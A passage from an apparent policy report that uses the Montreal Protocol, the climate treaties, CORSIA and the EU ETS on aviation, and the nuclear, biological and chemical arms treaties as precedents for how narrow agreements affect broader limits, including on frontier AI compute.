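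The treaty's biggest omission is nitrous oxide, which damages the ozone layer as CFCs do and comes mainly from fertiliser and manure. It is now the most important ozone-depleting substance, according to *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*, which attributes 54–69% of human emissions of the gas to food production. In July 2026 Lesotho asked the parties to request a scientific and technical assessment of it, then withdrew the proposal, saying it might raise the matter again. Jehn blames the farm lobby for the omission. Nitrous oxide emissions are also harder to eliminate than those of CFCs, because farmers can't simply buy a different fertiliser that supplies nitrogen without producing the gas.

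### The attempt to repeat it for climate

Governments copied the ozone treaties' form when they turned to climate change, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and adding the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for developed countries, in 1997. The United States responded very differently to Kyoto than it had to the Montreal Protocol. President Reagan had praised the Senate's unanimous approval of Montreal, whereas President George W. Bush cited a 95–0 Senate vote when he rejected Kyoto (Hannam, 2013).

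Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the contrast to American policymakers expecting the benefits to exceed the costs for the ozone treaty but not for Kyoto. Daniel Magraw objected in a published response that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Those differences also make the tools that worked for ozone less effective for climate change. Parties to the ozone treaty could ban trade in CFCs with outsiders because few products contained CFCs, as Jehn points out, whereas producing almost anything uses fossil fuels. Oil companies also have far fewer alternative products to sell than chemical companies had when they replaced CFCs.

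Committees have not closed this gap either. The UN's climate panel relied mostly on academics working on broad questions to assess ways to cut emissions, with little help from industry. An article in Issues in Science and Technology calls the results too vague to be useful and recommends dividing the problem into pieces small enough for engineers to solve. Jessica Green, a political scientist quoted by the University of Toronto (2021), replies to Sabel and Victor that such methods will remain limited until governments deal with the conflict between winners and losers.

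That conflict was plain at the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. *Divergences surface over the mitigation work programme* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that many developing countries rejected a standing committee on emission cuts and any use of the talks to impose national targets. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a two-thirds vote can bind a country that voted against a cut. The United States had left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, in January 2026.

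The climate treaties may still have helped. A draft decision from the same talks, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans, down from more than 4 °C in some projections made before Paris. Cheaper clean energy explains part of that drop, so the treaties can't account for all of it. Although the climate treaties copied the form of the ozone treaties, their controls have been slower and weaker.

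### From a chemical to its uses

The Protocol expanded from one group of chemicals to others that did similar damage and could also be replaced. The Kigali Amendment extended it from ozone loss to climate harm, but still involved the same kinds of equipment, many of the same companies and the same remedy of replacing the chemicals. From the beginning, the treaty capped each country's total supply of the listed chemicals, apart from feedstock, and let users decide where to cut, so it never grew from a ban on one use into a limit on the whole technology.

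The United States first banned CFCs in a single use, aerosols. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest had faded once CFCs were gone from aerosols. Lower forecasts of ozone loss and a new administration hostile to regulation also helped stop the plan. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than cancelled out the earlier fall in CFC use. For several years the aerosol ban looked like the furthest American limits would go, but it also gave American producers a reason to want their European rivals restricted.

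An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions resembles the aerosol ban, because it restricts a single use. A cap on training compute is closer to the Protocol, because it limits an input regardless of its use. The Protocol's growth is therefore better evidence that a modest compute cap could be tightened than that a ban on one military use could grow into a limit on frontier AI. The comparison is imperfect even for a compute cap, because DuPont had a more expensive replacement for CFCs to sell, and an AI company told to stop at a certain level of capability may have no such replacement.

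## Did CORSIA displace stronger rules on aviation emissions?

Aviation is a common example of a weak agreement keeping out stronger rules. In 2016 governments adopted CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. The European Union already had a law that would have charged airlines far more for the carbon dioxide from flights to and from Europe. The EU has never enforced most of that law, and the law's opponents now cite CORSIA as a reason not to enforce it. But the EU first retreated from the law in 2012, four years before governments adopted CORSIA, so CORSIA can't be the only reason the law wasn't fully enforced.

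### The European law and the retreat from it

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) is a carbon market that caps the total emissions of the industries it covers. The EU lowers the cap over time and issues allowances up to that amount. A company must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can trade allowances. In 2008 the EU passed a law adding aviation to the system from 2012. The law covered every flight into or out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. An airline flying from Los Angeles to Paris would have needed allowances for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over North America.

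*EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola 2026) attributes the resistance chiefly to China and the United States, which objected to the EU unilaterally pricing their airlines' emissions. India and other large economies also objected, and the US Congress passed a law to keep American airlines out of the scheme. In late 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed exempting flights between the EEA and the rest of the world for one year to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. The exemption became known as "stop the clock". The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) blamed American pressure in particular and asked the European Parliament to make sure the exemption ended automatically.

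The EU kept extending the exemption. In April 2014 the Parliament voted to extend it for four more years. The Finnish Green Satu Hassi said members had excused most of the industry in exchange for "the vague hope of future global action" (EU Reporter, *Greens critical of MEPs' aviation emissions vote*, 2014). ICAO adopted CORSIA in 2016, and the EU left the exemption in place.

The Parliament later changed its mind and voted to charge all departing flights, according to T&E's *Political divisions in Parliament delay expansion of EU carbon market*. National governments also had to agree, and their compromise with the Parliament for the 2023 revision of the law was weaker. It kept the exemption until the end of 2026 and, as Agence Europe reported, required the Commission to assess CORSIA that year. If CORSIA fell short, the EU could extend the carbon market to all departing flights.

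The European law probably helped to produce CORSIA. The Kyoto Protocol left international aviation to ICAO in 1997, but ICAO adopted no pricing scheme until the EU had passed its own and then suspended most of it on the condition that ICAO act. CORSIA was weaker than the EU law and was partly a way of getting rid of it.

### How CORSIA works

Under CORSIA an airline may emit as much as it likes, but it has to offset part of the total. To offset a tonne, the airline buys a credit from a project, often in a developing country, that is supposed to have prevented a tonne of emissions.

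Under CORSIA, airlines offset only emissions above a baseline. The 2016 design was meant to offset growth beyond 2020 levels. Then the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and a 2020 baseline would have made airlines offset a large part of the emissions from their normal traffic. Governments moved the baseline to 85% of 2019 emissions, which is much looser than the actual 2020 figure but probably stricter than they had in mind in 2016, when they expected traffic to keep growing until 2020.

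Participation is voluntary in the current phase, which runs from 2024 to 2026 (AIN, 2026). The number of volunteer states has risen from 88 in 2021 to 130, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026). The second phase, from 2027 to 2035, is mandatory for most states with significant international traffic, and the scheme is due to end after that.

CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. China, India, Brazil and Russia have stayed out, so airlines have not had to offset emissions from flights between Frankfurt and Beijing, for example. Brazzola puts CORSIA's coverage at around 60% of international aviation emissions. CORSIA also exempts operators that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights. The start of the mandatory phase may not close all of these gaps, because several large markets, including the United States, have not written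 CORSIA into national law, according to the *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), which urges the EU to widen its own scheme.

ICAO works out each airline's share with a sector growth factor, the fraction of the year's emissions on covered routes that lies above the baseline:

growth factor = (this year's emissions − baseline) ÷ this year's emissions

tonnes to offset = the airline's emissions on covered routes × growth factor

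Suppose, using invented figures, that all airlines together emitted 400 million tonnes on the covered routes in 2019 and emit 425 million this year. The baseline is 340 million, so the excess is 85 million tonnes. Dividing 85 by 425 gives a growth factor of 0.20. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes this year must then offset 400,000.

Every airline uses the same factor, so an airline's own emissions growth hardly affects the share it must offset. An airline that has kept its emissions flat since 2019 offsets 20% of them, the same share as a rival that has doubled its emissions. An airline that cuts its emissions by a tonne needs a fifth of a credit less.

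CORSIA credits traded at about $10–22 a tonne in mid-2026, and EU allowances at €66–93, according to Brazzola. The airline in the example would pay $4 million to $8.8 million under CORSIA. Under the EU system it would need an allowance for each of its 2 million tonnes, costing €132 million to €186 million, which is at least fifteen times as much even if a euro were worth only a dollar. Cutting a tonne of emissions saves an airline €66–93 under the EU system but $2–4.40 under CORSIA, which is far too little to make it buy cleaner fuel.

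It is also unclear how much the credits achieve, because experts dispute the quality of many of them. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), ICAO itself expects emissions from international flights to keep growing above the baseline because not every state takes part.

### The "only global" measure

ICAO's member states have passed resolutions that give CORSIA a special status. ICAO describes it as "the only global market-based measure" for carbon dioxide from international flights, meaning the only global measure that works through a price or trading. This is the best-known exclusivity clause in climate policy. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) cites two Assembly resolutions, A42-21 and A42-22, against other initiatives too, including some meant to raise money for climate and development.

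The clause is legally weaker than it sounds. Europeans can argue that the ETS is compatible with CORSIA because it is a regional scheme, not a global one. ICAO resolutions also do not override EU law, and in 2023 the EU legislated for a possible return to wider coverage without leaving CORSIA. At an ICAO conference in November 2026, Saudi Arabia called for CORSIA to be the only emissions scheme for international aviation, which suggests that the earlier resolutions had not settled the matter.

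The clause mattered more as an argument. In 2012 opponents had to argue that the EU had no right to charge foreign airlines. Since 2016 they have also been able to argue that the EU is going back on a deal it helped write. ICAO made this point in July 2026 when it recalled the EU's "instrumental role" in building the consensus.

Airlines have used CORSIA in the same way. Brazzola reports that until recently the industry regarded the scheme as inadequate. As the EU's decision approached, two trade bodies, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) and Airlines for Europe, began calling for a stronger CORSIA. Brazzola says their evident aim was to keep the ETS from covering international flights. The timing of this shift is fairly good evidence that the industry is using CORSIA to avoid the costlier ETS.

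### What the 2026 review found

The 2023 law required the Commission to report by 1 July 2026 on whether CORSIA's ambition and environmental integrity were in line with the Paris Agreement, and whether the participating countries accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. A negative finding obliged the Commission to propose extending the ETS to flights leaving the EEA "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

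The European Commission published its conclusion on 17 July. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says CORSIA "has not been sufficiently strengthened yet". GreenAir News, a trade publication, reports that the scheme had not met the criteria in the law.

But the Commission proposed to cover only some departing flights. It would keep the current scope in 2027 and 2028, then add flights from the EEA to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt from 2029. Routes to the poorest countries and to small island states would stay exempt. So would routes to airports where flights from the EEA emit less than 15,000 tonnes a year, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). Business jets would pay in both directions and at any distance. The table shows what an ordinary airline would owe on some typical routes.

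| Flight | In 2026 | From 2029, under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris to Madrid | EU allowances | EU allowances |
| Paris to Dubai | CORSIA | EU allowances, less the cost of CORSIA |
| Dubai to Paris | CORSIA | CORSIA |
| Paris to New York | CORSIA | CORSIA |
| Paris to Beijing | Nothing | CORSIA, if China takes part |

In 2032 the Commission would assess CORSIA again. If it found the scheme "ambitious, efficient and successful", the ETS would shrink back to roughly its present scope. If not, the Commission might propose to cover all departing flights.

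The Commission justifies the 5,000 km line by arguing that passengers on longer flights are the most likely to avoid the charge by changing planes at hubs outside Europe. Under the plan, someone flying nonstop from Paris to Bangkok would pay no EU carbon charge, while someone who changed planes in Dubai would pay for the first leg. This may help explain why Gulf states are among the plan's loudest opponents.

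Brazzola suggests instead that the line excludes the United States and China because charging those routes would have the worst political consequences. Aoife O'Leary of the campaign group Opportunity Green says the Commission "has given in to bullies", and points out that the circle includes North Africa even though it has relatively little traffic with Europe.

T&E estimates that the plan would add about 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the carbon market. Its *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* calculates that 47% of European aviation would still escape carbon pricing and that the EU would forgo about €4.2 billion by not covering every departing flight.

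The revenue figure looks reasonable. Brazzola says that covering all departures would add roughly 80 million tonnes a year to the 64 million already in the system. Subtracting T&E's 21 million leaves 59 million tonnes uncharged, which would raise €4.2 billion a year at €71 a tonne. By the same figures, the exempt share is 41%, a little below T&E's estimate, though T&E may count flights differently.

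American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead* (2026) estimates that covering all departures after 2032 would probably cost US airlines at least €9 billion a year, which is harder to believe. At the top of the 2026 price range, allowances for all 80 million tonnes from every airline would cost about €7.4 billion. Allowance prices would have to rise to several times that level before American carriers alone paid €9 billion.

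### Objections, and the position in December 2026

*UN aviation agency urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights* (Lecca, 2026) reports that ICAO had tried to prevent the proposal by writing to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on 15 May. After the Commission published it, ICAO called the extension "inconsistent with CORSIA's objective" and warned that airlines might pay twice for the same emissions and that global efforts would fragment.

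The objection that airlines would pay twice is weak, because the Commission's plan lets them deduct what they spend on CORSIA. CORSIA spending would also be small. An airline that emitted 100,000 tonnes on flights from Paris to Dubai would pay €8 million for allowances at €80 each. With the invented growth factor of 0.20 and credits at $16 each, it would pay $320,000 under CORSIA, or about 4% as much.

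The warning about fragmentation is more serious. IATA called the plan a repeat of "an historic error" that would cause acrimony and slow global efforts. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although the plan exempts ordinary commercial flights to the United States. The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines feared it would set a precedent for more regional schemes. In June, an aviation industry alliance had already warned von der Leyen of an international backlash, according to *European aviation sector warns Brussels climate targets could cause 'international backlash'* (Pacheco, 2026).

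Some EU governments share these fears. France, Czechia, Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Poland set out their position on 5 June, six weeks before the proposal, in the Council of the EU's *Publication of the ETS Aviation Commission's evaluation report* (2026). They defended the existing split, in which the ETS covers flights inside Europe and CORSIA covers the rest, as a carefully balanced compromise. They argued that a measure other countries saw as a substitute for CORSIA could weaken their commitment to it, just as its mandatory phase began and while large markets had yet to join. They asked the Commission to work within ICAO to strengthen CORSIA instead.

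Those six countries have about 29% of the EU's population. Governments representing more than 35% can block a law of this kind, so if all six voted against it, they might need only one more large country to block it. In the Parliament, Peter Liese, the German member in charge of the proposal, has opposed covering all departing flights, though the Commission's version stops well short of that.

The dispute then moved to ICAO's air transport conference in Montreal. Qatar proposed that ICAO study how the ETS would affect CORSIA, and several European countries disagreed with both Qatar and Saudi Arabia (Lampert, 2026, *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*). Corry (2026) reported on 2 December that Kuwait and Egypt also backed the Saudi position (*Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*).

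At that point the extension was still a proposal. The EU institutions aim to agree on the whole package in the first quarter of 2027, but the exemption lapses on 31 December 2026. Unless legislators prolong it separately, the original law will apply again from 1 January, including to flights to and from the United States and China. The industry has asked the Commission to prevent this. Airlines hand over allowances for each year's emissions the following year, so the EU would have time to restore the exemption before airlines had to hand over any for these flights. It has acted late before, in April 2014, when the Parliament voted after the first one-year exemption had run out.

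### Would Europe have charged long-haul flights without CORSIA?

People who see CORSIA as a ceiling can point to how long the exemption has lasted. In 2012 the Commission proposed exempting long-haul flights for one year, and under its latest plan they would remain exempt until at least 2032. Each time, the EU gave the global process as a reason to wait. The 2023 compromise is the best evidence for this view, because the Parliament had already voted for the stronger rule and governments could offer a review of CORSIA instead.

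CORSIA has not become much stronger in the meantime. Brazzola writes that the present deal is considered close to the most that ICAO's members will accept. A proposal called CORSIA Plus would have the EU accept only credits that meet the stricter standards of the Paris Agreement. Europe alone would need credits for about 80 million tonnes, but only about 32 million tonnes of eligible credits of any kind were available to all participating states in mid-2026. Brazzola also warns that the scheme would be very hard to undo and would commit Europe to offsetting permanently.

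CORSIA's defenders reply that there was no stronger rule left to displace. By the end of 2012 the EU had given way to pressure from the United States and China, and nothing suggests that those governments would have relented if the talks at ICAO had failed. On this view, the alternative to CORSIA was no price on emissions from most international flights. The defenders add that CORSIA has 130 participating states, whereas the ETS could never cover a flight from Singapore to Sydney.

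That last argument is flawed because a scheme can have many members and still require little of them. If airlines had to offset a fifth of their emissions on covered routes, as in the example above, a scheme that covered 60% of international emissions would offset about 12% of them, and the offsets would be too cheap to change how anyone flies.

The defenders' argument about diplomacy is stronger, and the Commission's choice of routes supports it. CORSIA applies to flights from Paris to both Dubai and New York, but the Commission proposed to charge only the flights to Dubai. It also left out flights to China, India and Brazil, which CORSIA had not covered. CORSIA therefore can't explain why the Commission was willing to charge some routes and not others. The two proposed explanations are fear of losing passengers to foreign hubs and fear of retaliation, and both fears would have existed without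 CORSIA.

CORSIA's effect probably differed by route. Flights to the United States and China would probably have stayed exempt with or without it. On shorter routes, to places such as Turkey, Morocco and the Gulf, the promise of a global scheme and then the scheme itself probably delayed a charge by several years. The delay began before any agreement, since ICAO talks that had produced nothing were enough to justify the first extensions. This judgement would be weaker if governments now rejected even the 5,000 km plan, because that would suggest the EU could not have charged those routes earlier either.

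Some of the current opposition has causes other than CORSIA. EasyJet and Ryanair used to support a wider ETS. Both fly mainly within Europe and already pay for allowances, so they had reason to want long-haul airlines to pay as well. In principle, a narrow rule can create supporters for a broader one in this way. But both airlines changed sides as the war in Iran roughly doubled the price of jet fuel, and Ryanair now also wants flights within Europe taken out of the ETS. Brazzola says the industry has used the price rise to argue for weaker climate rules generally. The ETS adds about €7 to the cost of the average flight within Europe, while the rise in fuel prices adds about €29.

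### What the review clause changed

Without the 2023 review clause, the EU could have extended the exemption again with little debate. The clause set a date, a partly numerical test, and a consequence. The Commission had to say publicly whether CORSIA was good enough, and once it had said no, it had to make a proposal. An AI agreement could copy all three features.

The EU put the clause in its own law, so it did not need ICAO's consent. ICAO also reviews CORSIA, most recently in 2025, but its members would have to agree to any change, and those that want a weak scheme can refuse. By contrast, neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States could stop the Commission from publishing its finding.

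The clause also came with a default that favours wider coverage. The exemption has an end date, so its supporters have to pass a new law to keep it, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to vote to stop the deeper CFC cut planned for 1998. This gives those who want wider coverage some bargaining power, but not much, because the Commission itself wants to avoid returning to the full scope of 2012.

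The threat of a bad review did not produce a stronger CORSIA. ICAO's members had three years' notice of the EU's test, but the Commission found that the scheme still fell short. The members may have doubted that the EU would act, which would have been sensible after more than a decade of extensions. The words "as appropriate" then allowed the Commission to respond to a finding about the whole scheme with a charge on only some routes.

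The review planned for 2032 looks weaker than the one in 2026. The 2023 law required a proposal for wider ETS coverage if the 2026 review's finding on CORSIA was negative. Under the new plan, according to the Commission's summary, the Commission "may consider" extending the ETS if CORSIA fails, but the ETS "will be reduced" if CORSIA succeeds.

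## What happened after narrow arms control treaties?

Arms control shows more directly than aviation what happens to the issues a narrow agreement leaves out. Negotiators have several times signed a treaty on the easier part of a problem and put off the rest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 governments began signing a treaty that banned biological weapons but not chemical ones. In 2011 the main owners of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, offered to give up mainly their oldest ones. That offer failed because many governments had already accepted a stricter ban.

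### The 1963 treaty and the dispute over detection

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was a fallback from a ban on all nuclear tests. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive fallout was turning up in wheat and milk. In late 1958 the two countries and Britain paused testing and began talks in Geneva on a complete ban.

The talks stalled over detection. A test in the air leaves debris that other countries can pick up from a distance, but a small underground test looks much like an earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that experts from both sides studied the problem in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

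A few months later, new American data suggested that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. The data were misleading because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

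The dispute then narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States usually proposed 20 visits, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits. If a government held five secret tests in a year and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have had about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one test site. Three visits would have had about a one-in-seven chance. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites instead, so both estimates are probably too low.

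By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven or eight visits. James Goodby, who drafted much of the American text, recalled in an interview published by ADST, a diplomatic oral history archive, that his colleagues thought they might manage with five. They did not believe the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three, and the Soviet Union would not accept more than that.

Both sides had concerns beyond seismology. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was. President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment, whatever inspectors could detect.

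A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. Eisenhower proposed such a ban in April 1959, and in August 1962 the Western side offered a choice between a full and a limited treaty. The Soviet Union rejected all of these proposals. Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by President Kennedy. The American envoy went to Moscow with instructions to try for the full ban first, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the limited one on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs made their support depend on conditions about future testing, so continued underground testing became part of the terms for ratification. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

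### Nuclear tests before and after

The table uses the yearly counts from Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, 1964 on | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, 1964 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
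| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 461 | 69 | 141 | 1,387 |

The three original parties never again tested in the air, but they carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) points out that the United States held more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The earlier period included the testing pause of 1958–1961, but the United States also held more tests in 1964–1968 (229) than in 1954–1958 (151), the five years before the pause. The Soviet Union held 75 in each of those periods.

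The Limited Test Ban Treaty succeeded as a health measure. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government estimate that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Burr and Montford judge that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

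### Did the treaty end the protests?

In 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause in nuclear testing to continue, and 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Boyer found that this concern fell away after the Senate approved the test-ban treaty. By 1965 only 16% named war, and it soon dropped off the list of urgent problems. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 turned up. SANE, the leading test-ban group, shifted its effort to the Vietnam War and in 1969 dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

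Boyer's first explanation, that the treaties of this period gave an appearance of progress, is close to crowding out. He adds several others. Once testing moved underground, mushroom clouds disappeared from the news. Nuclear power made the atom seem useful and friendly. Strategy had become a subject for specialists, who argued that each side's power to retaliate would deter the other from attacking. Their theory suggested that the weapons could sit safely in their silos forever. Then the Vietnam War took up the activists' energy, and the young radicals of the New Left had little patience with respectable groups like SANE.

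By January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was writing that the public had turned to other things, and the Student Peace Union collapsed a few months later. The United States did not greatly escalate the war in Vietnam until February 1965, so the war can't explain how the decline began, though it probably explains why the decline lasted.

The two polls alone can't separate the treaty's effect from other causes. They were taken six years apart, with the Berlin and Cuban crises in between, and the same editor listed the end of the Cuban crisis and better relations with Moscow alongside the treaty as reasons for the change.

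Many of the protesters had also got what they asked for. A parent who marched because of radioactive strontium in milk had no reason to keep marching once the fallout stopped. Such a parent could stop without believing that the treaty had dealt with the danger of nuclear war, but either way the campaign for a full ban lost its supporters. The loss wasn't permanent, as a new wave of protest against nuclear weapons grew up in the early 1980s, with the treaty still in force.

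### From the partial ban to the full one

The historian Lawrence Wittner defends the treaty in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (2023), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. He concedes that public pressure fell once people stopped worrying about fallout. But he argues that the treaty proved arms control was possible and opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and eventually to the full test ban of 1996.

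The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) reports the US State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent. It also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

The test ban plausibly helped lead to the NPT, since the two treaties were only five years apart and the same governments led both. But they also had the same motive. Kennedy wanted a test ban largely because he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and that fear would have pushed Washington and Moscow towards something like the NPT even if the test ban talks had failed.

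The preamble of the 1963 partial test ban treaty committed its parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and the NPT's preamble repeated the aim. When the NPT's members made that treaty permanent in 1995, they agreed to finish a full test ban by 1996. The promise helped governments that already wanted a full ban, but for three decades it did not persuade the others to accept one.

A third of the members of the Partial Test Ban Treaty could call a conference to amend it, and in 1991 they held one to turn it into a full test ban. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed. The countries that a full ban would have restricted most could therefore veto it, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a two-thirds vote can tighten the controls.

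The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried again to negotiate a full nuclear test ban in 1977–1980. By then the Soviet Union had accepted monitoring stations on its territory and, in principle, inspections. American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs still opposed a full ban, and the talks lapsed as relations worsened. Detecting tests had become less of an obstacle, but after years of testing underground, the United States and the Soviet Union both had laboratories and weapons programmes that relied on these tests.

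The breakthrough came with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiators started work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1994. The Geneva talks required consensus and ended in August 1996 without reaching it. The UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote, which was unusual for a disarmament treaty, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

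The CTBT is still not in force. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But it takes effect only when all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear facilities have ratified it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists nine whose ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

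Governments mostly behave as if the test ban applied. Its monitoring network is running, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. That restraint now looks less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. By September 2026, the United States had not done so.

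The partial ban probably did not prevent a full one in 1963, because the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections and the Senate would almost certainly have refused so few. It may have prevented a later one. Fallout was the campaign's best argument, and once the treaty removed it, for the next fifteen or twenty years few voters asked their governments to stop testing. Without the treaty, though, there would have been more fallout and no assurance of ever getting a full ban, so on balance the partial ban seems to have been worthwhile.

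### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. They were unpredictable, few armies relied on them, and it looked possible to ban them soon. Chemical weapons were much harder to ban. Armies had used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, both superpowers held large stocks of nerve agents, and neither would destroy its stocks without some way to check on the other.

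The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries objected to negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons. They feared that talks on chemical weapons, the harder problem, would stall once biological weapons were banned, and that banning one kind of weapon might make the other look acceptable. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

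Article IX of the convention was meant to address the fear that talks would stall. Each party promises to "continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning chemical weapons. The article requires parties to negotiate but not to agree, and it sets no deadline and no consequences if the talks fail. A government could send a delegation to Geneva every year, object to every draft and still claim to be complying.

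The objectors were right about the delay. Nearly 21 years passed before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in 1988. The United States resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year pause.

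Iraq's chemical attacks gave the talks much of their urgency. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections that a country could not refuse, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile until other countries had joined. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention kept the subject on the agenda and gave impatient governments a commitment to cite, but it is hard to identify a moment when it changed a major power's position. The chemical weapons treaty and the full test ban were finished within four years of each other, soon after the Cold War ended, although the promises behind them were 21 and 33 years old. Better relations between the superpowers probably mattered more than either promise.

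A joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons would almost certainly not have been quicker in 1972, given the size of the chemical stockpiles and the Soviet dislike of inspectors. If Britain had lost its argument for treating biological weapons separately, there would probably have been no new treaty on either kind of weapon for many years. That would have made less difference to the two largest biological weapons programmes than it seems, because the United States had already ended its own, and the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its work, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992.

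The biological weapons treaty ended up weaker than the chemical one, although those who objected to separating them had worried about the chemical one. Governments thought biological weapons had little military use, so they signed a ban with no inspections. The chemical treaty took two more decades to negotiate, but it included compulsory declarations and a permanent inspectorate, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. When the convention turned 50 in 2022, it still had no inspectors. If governments had waited for a joint treaty, the same inspectorate might now cover both kinds of weapons, but there would have been no ban on possessing biological weapons in the meantime.

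### The 2011 draft on cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill whoever finds them, sometimes decades later. Governments first discussed limits within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons by consensus. When those talks stalled in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, and it came into force in August 2010. It bans nearly all cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not join.

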